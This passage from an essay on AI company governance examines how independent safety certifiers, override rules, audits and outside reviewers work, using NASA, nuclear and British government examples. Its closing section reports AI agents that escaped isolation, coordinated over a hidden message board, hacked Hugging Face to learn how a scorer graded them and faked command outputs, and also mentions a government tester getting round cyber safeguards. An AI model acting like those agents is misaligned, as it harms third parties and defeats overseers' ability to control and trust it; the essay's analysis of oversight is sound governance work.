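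The record since then is mixed. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on a test flight, and five of its thrusters failed on the approach. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA's investigation, released in February 2026, found that thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights. NASA had accepted the risk without resolving the underlying overheating problem. In the arguments over how to bring the astronauts home, some staff felt they had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill". Jared Isaacman, who now runs NASA, said witnesses described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

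The cautious side won in the end, and NASA brought the capsule back empty. It is hard to know how much the separate chains contributed to that decision. They did not stop managers from accepting the thruster risk before launch, or make it comfortable to disagree.

A technical authority can keep its reporting line and formal powers but lose the people who would use them. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, said in its latest annual report that technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that the panel was concerned that staff departures, leadership changes and uncertain budgets were putting effective oversight at risk.

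### Influence without authority

Many reviewers have no power to refuse anything. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who had run the civil rights office at the US Department of Homeland Security, studied them in *Offices of Goodness* (2014). She uses the title phrase for units inside an agency that promote a value, such as civil liberties, that is not the agency's main business. Such an office has to persuade its colleagues, who stop inviting it to meetings if it objects too often. If it tries too hard to be useful, it may come to share their view of what is acceptable.

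Schlanger found that these offices have more influence when the agency must consult them before it issues a policy, when they can investigate complaints, and when they report to Congress or have outside allies. These tools are also useful for an AI company's safety team, particularly the right to see every launch plan before anyone approves it. Her evidence comes largely from one department and partly from her own time there, so it is better for understanding how such an office gains influence than for measuring how often it succeeds.

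What has since happened to her former office shows how far that influence depends on the host. In March 2025 the department moved to lay off nearly all the office's staff, and a spokesperson accused it and two other oversight offices of obstructing immigration enforcement. Congress had created the office by statute, and after advocacy groups sued, the department said it would keep performing the duties the law required. A company's safety team has no statute protecting it, and the company's leaders could lay off nearly all its staff in an ordinary budget round.

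A board committee can make this harder by setting the certifier's budget itself, for two or three years at a time, and tying it to the number of models under review. At an AI company the budget has to cover computing power as well as salaries. Otherwise, a certifier who must borrow processors from the research division to test its models will have to wait until the division has some to spare.

### What the certifier may see

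A serious objection to all this protection is that it could produce a certifier who is fully independent but doesn't understand the model. Colleagues may stop talking to a certifier who has no share in their success and cannot easily be moved from the post. Good engineers generally prefer building systems to judging them, and someone who leaves the research team will fall behind within months.

The Starliner case partly supports the objection. NASA had bought the capsule under a fixed-price contract and had little involvement in its design. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), Isaacman concluded that this had left the agency without the knowledge "required to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft". NASA's reviewers could refuse certification, but they knew too little about the thrusters to be sure when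 they should.

The reform in Gujarat did not make the auditors less skilled, since many of the same firms went on doing the same tests. NASA's trouble came from a decision not to collect information. A certifier can be separate from the product team and still work in the same building and attend the same meetings, as long as the product team does not choose what the certifier sees.

A company can give the certifier a right to see raw test results and incident records, to interview any employee, and to order further tests at the company's expense. The certifier should follow a model from early in its training, without helping to decide how to build it. Expertise is harder to maintain than access. Experienced researchers could serve as certifiers for two or three years and then go back to their old jobs, but they would return to managers whose launches they might have blocked. The company can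 reduce this problem by guaranteeing them a post at the same rank in another division. Short postings also conflict with the long fixed term that best protects a head of safety, so rotation probably suits the certifier's staff better than the certifier.

Some information is dangerous to share even inside the company. For internal auditors, Gomez and colleagues propose tiers of access, secure rooms that documents cannot leave, and permissions that expire. The same methods would work for a certifier. They are slower than open access, but they make it harder for the company to use sensitivity as an excuse for withholding material.

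### Internal audit at AI companies

Proposals for AI companies tend to give internal auditors the strongest protections, with the board approving their annual audit plan. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, pushes in this direction. It requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage the gravest risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent.

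Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit: those of a model's behaviour, those of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and those of governance (release decisions and the controls on overriding them). Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive, delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways to misuse a model. Audits of governance cost less and stay valid for longer. A company starting from nothing would do well to begin with governance, because an auditor with no machine-learning expertise can still find out whether the chief executive chose the certifier, sets their bonus or has approved waivers.

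They also compare entirely in-house teams, which keep secrets more easily, with outside providers, which look more independent. They favour a permanent in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The Gujarat evidence suggests adding that the board committee should choose and pay those specialists, because specialists hired by management would have the same reason to please their client as the old pollution auditors had.

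By the figures Gomez and colleagues cite, a major AI model appears roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases, too late to stop any of them. But auditors could do for the certifier what the back-checkers did in Gujarat, by reopening a random sample of approvals without warning soon after they were given. The certifier would then have a reason to be accurate even when nobody expected trouble.

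Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) goes further in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which proposes safeguards for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Congress would authorise a board of technical experts to approve or block the training of new models. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe and a different team would manage it. Staff could object anonymously through a representative, and someone would have to resolve each objection rather than just file it. A private company could adopt this objection process now, and it would have made it easier for some NASA engineers to press their concerns.

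The evidence that internal audit reduces risk is thin. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The survey was small and measured people's impressions. Schuett also cites research that links internal audit to better controls and fraud detection, but fraud is a more familiar problem than a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

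All these arrangements depend on the board, whose directors would appoint the certifier, set the budget, hear complaints and approve any dismissal. At a company run by its founder, the directors may owe their seats to the founder they are supposed to restrain. A designer should therefore ask the same six questions about the committee's members as about the certifier, starting with who appoints them.

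## Writing the rules for approval, refusal and override

Leaders can bypass even a well-protected certifier if the company's rules leave open which activities need a certificate and what happens after a refusal. If the invented company required a certificate only for a public release, and the head of safety refused one on Friday, the chief executive could cancel Monday's launch and give the model to 2,000 of the company's engineers instead without breaking any rule.

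### Why public release is too late

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect AI companies to use their most capable models internally before anyone else has access. They reason that AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do that work is worth a great deal to the company, which may prefer not to share it with rivals. The company might never release some models, and a certificate required only for release would never apply to them.

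Internal models can also be more dangerous than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. It also has no customers or independent researchers who might notice when it misbehaves. The Hugging Face breach, for instance, happened during testing.

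Stix and colleagues propose testing models before any internal use for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They also want a dedicated board to oversee decisions on internal deployment. GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment test at the same point, before staff could use it. This is the right time for a check, but OpenAI's safety overview leaves out who, if anyone, may approve a model after it fails.

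The law helps only a little. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework that covers using a model extensively inside the company as well as releasing it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the framework must address the risk that a model gets round the company's own oversight. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. But Kwon and Casper found that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act defines "extensively".

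Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment is disputed, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides. The Act applies to companies that put a system into service, which could include using it themselves. It exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service. A company using a model to design its successor would probably claim one of these exemptions. Anyone writing certification rules should therefore not rely on the law to define internal deployment.

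### Choosing the triggers

A trigger works best when an engineer can tell whether it applies without asking a lawyer. The thresholds below are suggestions that a company would have to adjust to its own systems.

| Event | The company needs a certificate when | What the certifier has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training milestone | Training has used twice the computing power it had at the last certificate, or a dangerous ability passes a set score | Whether training can continue under the present security |
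| Internal deployment | Anyone outside the test team gets access, or the model gains the power to change code or start training runs | Whether the model is safe with those people and powers |
| Release | Anyone outside the company gets access, even to a "preview" or "experiment" | Whether the safeguards hold against the public |
| Major update | Engineers retrain the model, weaken a safeguard or connect a new tool | Whether the earlier tests still apply |
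| New use | The model moves to a task where its mistakes would do different harm | Whether anyone has tested it for that task |

New uses are the easiest to miss because the model may not change. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, gives the example of a system that a company adopts to summarise documents and later uses to rank or screen them. The original approval remains on file, although nobody reviewed the new use. She recommends that boards record at each review whether the system still has the role they approved.

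A company may update an internal model every day, too often for a certifier to review every change. A certificate can instead let engineers make changes within set limits, such as keeping the same tools and group of users and keeping test scores within a stated range. Staff should compare each new version with the one the certifier approved, not with the previous day's, because a hundred small changes could add up to a very different model without any of them counting as major.

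The certifier should also decide whether a change is major. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must reassess their riskiest models when capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper note that the developers themselves decide which changes are material.

### Six forms of override

If an activity requires a certificate, the rules have to specify what leaders may do when the certifier refuses to issue one. The table lists the options from the weakest constraint on leaders to the strongest.

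| Form of override | What leaders must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded | Give the order | Nobody may be able to prove that there was a refusal |
| Recorded with reasons | Sign a document that answers the refusal | Nobody else has to read it |
| Reported to the board | Send the document to the directors | Directors may get it too late or do nothing |
| Published | Let outsiders read the refusal and the reasons | The harm may already have happened |
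| Second independent consent | Persuade somebody they do not control | That person may be absent or compliant |
| None allowed | Change the plan until the certifier approves | A mistaken refusal stands |

Even a private record has some value, because the chief executive must sign a statement that the safeguards failed and the company is going ahead. A company can also combine forms, for example by requiring both a second consent and publication.

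Two existing systems, one American and one British, show how the stronger forms work in practice.

### Research ethics boards: officials may block but not approve

American universities and hospitals that run federally funded research on people must get approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks whether a study treats its participants ethically. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* (45 CFR 46.112), officials of the institution may review a study that an IRB has approved and override the approval, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". The Food and Drug Administration's regulations on research contain the same restriction, according to the eCFR's *Review by institution*.

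A university president can therefore stop an approved study because it costs too much or would embarrass the university, but cannot start one that the board refused. Under this rule, a chief executive would still decide which certified products to release and would lose only the power to release uncertified ones, which is a smaller loss than the phrase "the safety team has a veto" implies.

If a board refuses a good study by mistake, no superior at the institution can overrule it, so the researchers have to revise the study or convince the board. This drawback seems acceptable when the people at risk did not make the decision and a mistaken refusal mostly causes delay.

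The rule has two gaps that a company should not copy. It requires approval by "an IRB", so this sentence alone would not stop researchers from taking a refused study to a different board. It also does not protect board members from pressure to change their minds. If a company copied the rule, its leaders could not override a refusal, but they could still look for another signer or pressure the existing one.

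### Ministerial directions: an order in writing

British ministers can overrule their officials, but only in writing. Each government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* requires that spending to have legal and parliamentary authority, meet high standards of public conduct, give good value and be feasible.

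An accounting officer who thinks a minister's plan fails one of these standards should look for a way to change the plan. If the minister wants to proceed anyway, the officer must ask for a formal written order, called a ministerial direction, and state which standard the plan fails. An oral order needs prompt written confirmation. The officer then carries out the order "without further ado".

The officer also promptly sends the request and the direction to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government for Parliament, and sends copies to the Treasury and two parliamentary committees. The officer publishes both documents unless the public interest requires secrecy, but the auditor and committees receive them even then.

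The minister becomes answerable for the decision, but the officer's judgement does not change. A direction cannot make unlawful spending lawful, and nobody asks the officer to sign a statement that bad value is good value. Leaving the officer's judgement unchanged is probably the most useful feature for a company to copy, because an override then never produces a false certificate.

In an unusually quick case, Cat Little, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, told the Prime Minister on 16 February 2026 that she needed a direction before agreeing a settlement with the departing Cabinet Secretary. She cited precedent and uncertain value for money. Starmer (2026), in *Letter from the Prime Minister to Cat Little CB*, replied the same day that he was satisfied the settlement was in the public interest. The Cabinet Office published both letters that day in *Cabinet Secretary* (2026).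 The Prime Minister gave his reasoning in one sentence, so a duty to give reasons does not guarantee a full explanation.

### How often ministers use them

Ministerial directions used to be rare. Durrant (2021), in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, counted 19 in 2020, up from an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. Fourteen of the 19 concerned the Covid-19 pandemic. The Northern Ireland Audit Office counted 82 at Westminster between April 1998 and October 2022, 26 of them from 2020 onwards.

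Low numbers of directions could mean that officials and ministers settle most disagreements by changing the plan, or that officials are afraid to ask for a direction. Prospect's *No minister* suggests that requesting one may limit an official's career, while ministers rarely suffer for giving one. In the National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money*, Amyas Morse, then head of the office, wrote that ministers' goals weighed increasingly heavily on accounting officers, partly because ministers had become more involved in civil service appointments. A written direction therefore works only if the official who requests it is also protected.

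Publication is less reliable than the rule suggests. *Ministerial Directions*, the government's official list, says there has been a presumption of publication since 2011. But Durrant found that some directions took many months to appear, including one on London's proposed Garden Bridge. A Treasury minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the government does not publish information on confidential directions (Murray, 2026, *Ministerial Powers*). The public total may therefore be too low.

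### Northern Ireland's second consent

In Northern Ireland, a minister's direction needs a second consent after it is issued, from the finance minister or, if it affects other departments, from the whole Executive. In very urgent cases the First Minister and deputy First Minister can approve it together. The audit office counted 105 directions between 1998 and October 2022, more than at Westminster. Scotland had five and Wales one. Most of Northern Ireland's came during the pandemic, and the audit office could not explain the rest of the difference. A second consent may make people more willing to ask for an override, rather than less, because they can share responsibility for it.

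It also failed in 2022, after the Executive had collapsed. BBC's *Stormont budget* reports that three departing ministers authorised more than £320 million of spending without the finance minister's approval. According to the audit office, three directions were still waiting for a decision when the finance minister left office. When the audit office reported, no committee had examined the latest 14 directions because the Assembly was not sitting. agendaNi's *Ministerial directions* explains that the committee cannot reverse a direction even when it does examine one.

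A company that wants a second person's consent should name a stand-in for that person and state that no answer counts as a refusal.

### Why allow overrides at all

The best reason to allow overrides is that certifiers make mistakes. Durrant gives a public example from the 2008 financial crisis, when the chancellor, Alistair Darling, directed Treasury officials to guarantee British savings in Icelandic banks. Darling did not have to show that the officials were wrong about value for money, because he could weigh considerations that their test left out.

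A refusal may also do harm by delaying a medical tool, for example, and people will rarely blame the certifier for the lost benefits. Leaders also answer for the whole organisation, so they have a claim to decide how to balance its risks, although a company's shareholders may profit from a release that harms other people.

In the invented example at the start, a careful certifier refused 40 safe releases and 80 unsafe ones, so leaders who overruled refusals at random would be right one time in three. Suppose an unsafe release does ten times as much damage as wrongly holding back a safe one. An override then makes sense only if leaders are more than 91 per cent sure that the release is safe, which is odds of 10 to 1. The odds that a refused release is safe start at 1 to 2, so leaders need evidence that is at least 20 times as likely to appear when a release is safe as when it is unsafe.

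A chief executive who has read only the same test results as the head of safety is unlikely to have evidence that strong. But if an unsafe release would do no more damage than a mistaken delay, evidence that is twice as likely to appear when a release is safe as when it is unsafe would be enough. A sensible company would therefore let a manager overrule a refusal about a minor fault, require a second approval where many people could be hurt, and allow no override where the law forbids the activity.

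### Emergencies

Most rules also need an exception for emergencies. Leaders may be tempted to use it when they are merely in a hurry, especially if the rule doesn't define urgency, as in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Britain's HM Treasury has tighter rules for crises. Its *Spending in a Crisis* (May 2026) says that departures from its normal rules should be in writing, have a time limit, and go to Parliament and its auditor. Officials should also review them regularly. A minister's direction must cover specific spending, so it cannot suspend the standards for everything at once. The covering letter, *DAO 03/26 Spending in a Crisis* (2026), reminds accounting officers that they remain responsible for the four standards throughout.

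If a department cannot reach the Treasury in time, its accounting officer may go ahead at their own risk. The Treasury will approve the spending afterwards only if it would have agreed at the time. This is also a good test for an AI company, because a risky decision doesn't count as justified just because it turned out well.

A company should define an emergency as a situation in which a system already in use is causing harm, or is about to, and a quick change would reduce that harm. If criminals find a way to make a public model write working attack code, engineers may have to update it within the hour. A competitor's launch is not an emergency. Nobody should need a certificate to switch a model off or return to an earlier version whose certificate is still valid.

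### A model clause

The clause below is for models that could do severe harm. It assumes the board has a committee with no executives on it. The company can adjust the time limits.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| No listed activity may start without a valid certificate. The certifier decides what the list covers, and the release software requires the certificate. | Declaring the review unnecessary, or going ahead without asking |
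| A certificate covers one version and one use. It expires after 90 days, or earlier if another listed event occurs. | Stretching an old approval |
| The certifier answers within ten working days of receiving the full results. If the certifier is absent or late, a deputy named in advance by the committee decides. After a refusal, nobody else may certify that version without the committee's permission. | Asking another signer, and endless delay |
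| The certifier may withdraw a refusal only in writing and with new evidence. The committee receives the refusal and the withdrawal at least 24 hours before the activity starts. | Pressing the certifier |
| A looser standard takes effect 90 days after the committee approves and publishes it, and never applies to a model already under review. | Changing the standard |
| The committee receives ten working days' notice of any proposal to dismiss or transfer the certifier, and makes the decision. Existing refusals stay in force. | Removing the certifier |
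| The chief executive may override a refusal only by a signed order that names the version, the failed test and the reasons. It takes effect only if the committee consents after hearing the certifier alone. The company publishes both documents within 30 days. | Overruling the refusal in private |
| Nobody may override a refusal on the ground that the activity is unlawful. | Treating a legal limit as a business risk |
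| In an emergency, the head of security may make the smallest change that reduces the harm. The certifier hears at once, and the permission ends after 72 hours. | Using urgency as a general excuse |

The rule on substitutes would have mattered in March 2004, when the White House Counsel signed in place of the Attorney General. It still allows a substitute when the certifier is ill, since a company should not have to stop work because one person is in hospital.

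Delaying the effect of a loosened standard for three months is stricter than California's law. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* summarises the law as requiring a developer to publish a material change to its framework, with a short reason, within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen its standard on Friday, release the model on Monday and explain the change the following month. The clause would prevent this, but it would also keep an outdated standard in force for three months. If that is unacceptable in a particular case, the chief executive can openly request an override. A stricter standard can take effect immediately.

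The rule on withdrawn refusals is harder to enforce, because pressure often happens in conversation and leaves no trace. A certifier who gives in can usually find some new evidence to cite. But the committee would at least see both documents and could ask what had changed, which the officials in charge of Challenger's launch had no chance to do.

### From Friday to Monday under the clause

At 9 a.m. on Friday, the invented company's head of safety refuses to certify Monday's release. Testers got past the safeguards against network attacks in 30 of 200 attempts, and the standard allows at most five. The refusal goes to the chief executive and the board committee at the same time, and the release software stays locked.

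At 11 a.m., the chief executive asks the deputy head of safety to look at the results. The deputy may give an opinion but cannot sign, because the head of safety is neither absent nor late. The product manager suggests a "limited preview" for 500 customers. The head of safety decides that the preview counts as a release.

**1 p.m.** Someone proposes raising the limit from five successful attempts to 40. The committee could consider that, but the new limit would not apply to this model. Giving the model to the company's engineers over the weekend would require a separate internal deployment certificate, which the head of safety also declines to give.

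At 3 p.m., the chief executive and the head of safety look for a version of the plan that would pass. Engineers think they can repair the safeguards by Wednesday. The chief executive thinks that is too late because a competitor expects to launch on Tuesday.

At 6 p.m., the chief executive signs an override order, naming the version and the failed test and arguing that attackers can already get the same help from other models. That argument deserves consideration, and the head of safety might have underrated it.

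The committee meets by video at 10 a.m. on Saturday. It hears the head of safety alone for 40 minutes and then the chief executive. Both agree that the argument depends on a fact nobody has checked, so the committee asks for a comparison with the models already on sale. The safety team has its own computing power and starts that afternoon.

At 5 p.m. on Sunday, the committee receives the test results. The best model on sale completes 12 of the 50 attack tasks, and the new one completes 31 of the same set. The committee decides that the release would add substantially to the risk and withholds consent, so the head of safety's refusal now binds the chief executive.

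The company does not launch at 9 a.m. on Monday. The engineers deliver the repair on Wednesday, and testers succeed once in 200 attempts against the new version. The head of safety certifies it for 90 days on Thursday morning, and the company releases it that afternoon, three days late.

If the new model had completed 13 tasks, the committee might reasonably have consented on Sunday, and the company would have launched on Monday with a refusal on file. It would have had to publish the refusal and the chief executive's order within 30 days, and it could not have told customers that its head of safety had approved the model.

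## How far outside the organisation the reviewer should sit

Everyone who dealt with the invented company's refusal that weekend either worked for the company or sat on its board. A designer could put the reviewer in another firm or in government, where the chief executive has less power over them. But outsiders usually see less, hear about problems later and take longer to answer.

| Position | Who can get rid of the reviewer | Access | Speed | Knowledge |
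|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the deploying unit | The product manager | Sees the work as it happens | Hours | Knows the system best |
| Elsewhere in the organisation | The chief executive | Good if colleagues cooperate | Days | Good, but fades |
| Board committee | Shareholders or other directors | Mostly summaries | Days or weeks | Usually general |
| Paid third party | The company, by hiring somebody else | Whatever the contract allows | Weeks | Strong on testing, weak on this company |
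| Public regulator | Politicians | Can demand documents if the law allows | Months | Struggles to recruit specialists |

Reviewers further down the table are not always more independent. Directors whom the founder cannot remove may be freer to object than an evaluation firm that wants next year's contract. An outside firm that first heard of the model on Friday would probably not have read the test results by Monday, so outsiders can affect a release only if they start work well before it.

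Sitting further outside the organisation does not give a reviewer more power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a general way round OpenAI's cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI is entirely independent of OpenAI, but it relied on the company's cooperation and could not delay the release.

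### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible both for encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and for deciding whether those stations were safe enough to license. Two years later a group of companies applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's panel of expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission granted a construction permit anyway and at first refused to publish the advice. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

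Congress first tried a modest remedy in 1957, when it established the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety by law and required it to review every power reactor and publish its conclusions. The commission could still reject the committee's advice, but the public could now see what that advice was.

By the early 1970s the conflict extended to safety research, because the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators relied for much of it on the division that developed reactors. Small experiments in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core. At public hearings that began in 1972, experts from the commission's staff and laboratories testified that they doubted its cooling rules. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975, and a separate agency, later absorbed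 into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

Many of the same people carried on regulating under the new name. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work, even though Congress had changed the reporting lines.

### How the separation has weakened since 2025

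The NRC's five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and by law the president may remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 13 June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without alleging any of these grounds. A White House spokesperson said that organisations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals.

Three weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose advice on Fermi 1 the old commission had rejected, to the minimum the law requires.

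On the same day he ordered the Department of Energy to let companies build test reactors outside the national laboratories with the department's approval instead of an NRC licence. The department chose 11 projects that August, and at least three reactors were meant to start a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. The department also lends money to nuclear companies, supplies fuel to some of them and pays for their research, so for these reactors one body again both promotes the technology and approves it. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had cut hundreds of pages from its internal safety rules for the programme and had shown the new versions to the companies but not the public.

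The NRC has also been ordered to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested. The independent regulator would therefore examine less of a design once the promoting department had approved it.

There is a serious case for these changes. Trump's order pointed out that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. High construction costs and cheap gas explain much of that, but a regulator whose only job is safety is also blamed for accidents and almost never for power stations that don't get built. Congress had a similar worry in 2024, when it told the NRC to update its mission so that regulation would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear power. Test reactors are also small, and the department has decades of experience in running its own.

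Congress has not repealed the 1974 split. The administration weakened it by removing a reviewer and sending some applicants to another signer. A chief executive might do the same with a head of safety, but the administration's dismissal and orders were public the same day, so members of Congress and the courts could respond.

### Nimrod: outsiders who did not look

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped onto a very hot air duct.

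The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the document for a Ministry of Defence project team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The project team assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and treated the exercise as paperwork. QinetiQ supported the result without having read BAE's reports.

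QinetiQ's position outside the ministry did not help, because its staff did not read the documents they were supposed to review. It may have done harm, since an independent adviser's support made the safety case look better checked than it was. Haddon-Cave also found that years of cuts and reorganisation had distracted the ministry from airworthiness.

Following his recommendations, Britain created the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. It writes the safety rules for military flying and checks whether the services follow them. It is separate from the teams that buy and fly the aircraft but belongs to the same ministry. In 2015 it became part of a wider Defence Safety Authority. Under its rules, named senior officers are personally responsible for the risk to life in the flying they command, and must stop the flying if that risk becomes unacceptable.

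A regulator inside the ministry can give its staff access to secret documents and recruit people who have flown in combat. A civilian regulator would struggle to match that. But the defence secretary oversees both the regulator and the people it regulates, so the regulator's refusals ultimately depend on that minister's support. Fatal accidents are probably too rare to show whether the new regulator has made flying safer.

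### Proposals for outside review of AI companies

The least intrusive proposal for AI is for an outside firm to check whether a company follows its own frontier safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could be done. It distinguishes such a check from an adequacy review, which would assess whether the framework would keep the risks acceptable if the company followed it.

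Their proposal has several versions, which vary in strictness. In the minimal version, one of the four largest accounting firms reads the company's published policies and organisation charts, the company announces that a review took place, and failing the review delays nothing. In the most demanding version, accountants and technical specialists also interview staff and inspect the company's systems every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain activities until it complies in key areas.

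A compliance review would find little wrong with an override that the rules allow. If OpenAI's leaders released a model against the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, the reviewer would have to report that the company had followed its framework. Compliance reviews are most useful where the framework contains a firm promise, such as a binding refusal or a duty to tell the board.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader role for auditors, who would check a company's claims and also judge its practices against the law and industry best practice. They would look at internal deployment, information security and how the company makes decisions, as well as individual models. Because models change constantly, the auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when one of them stopped being true.

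They grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system.
- At level 2 the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's word and looks at the organisation as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach this soon.
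- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

They ask for model internals, training records, minutes and staff interviews, with more access at higher levels. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict secrecy agreements.

They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient one. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that has overseen accounting firms since the Enron scandal, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research,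 and would gain from more demand for audits. Their estimates of the benefits therefore need close examination, although accountants also designed much of financial auditing.

Companies might accept audits if large customers or insurers require them. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs an auditing institute, thinks they could, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

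Outside reviewers also bring risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found that various kinds of third parties had caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews also take up managers' time, and a careless review may give false comfort, as QinetiQ's did.

### The Hugging Face breach, seen from five positions

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, and people in all five positions have since looked at some part of what happened.

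OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team close to the models noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed. Their staff accidentally wiped it while rebuilding the software it ran on, and then testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had built another. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI did not connect its own models to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

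OpenAI then investigated itself, with what it called "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" of its board (OpenAI, 2026), and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A lawsuit comes long after the damage, but a court can order a company to hand over documents that an invited reviewer has no power to demand.

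The most detailed outside account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another non-profit. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many had received hacking exercises that could not be solved as intended, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would mark them. In at least 7 per cent of the records, agents had faked the output of some commands, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot.

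OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and the collection grew to about 1,300. They then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, but it would have been hard to hide the same agents from both.

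The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and praised their openness. But they could answer only seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI had defined. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were outside the scope, so the investigators could not examine why the warning signs in May had not reached the people in charge. That is probably the most important question about the affair for anyone designing an internal review.

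The investigators also could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked everyone's access to it, including its own researchers'. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to have GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining 5 per cent, read much of the material. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it did not say explicitly that an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them, but could not rule it out.

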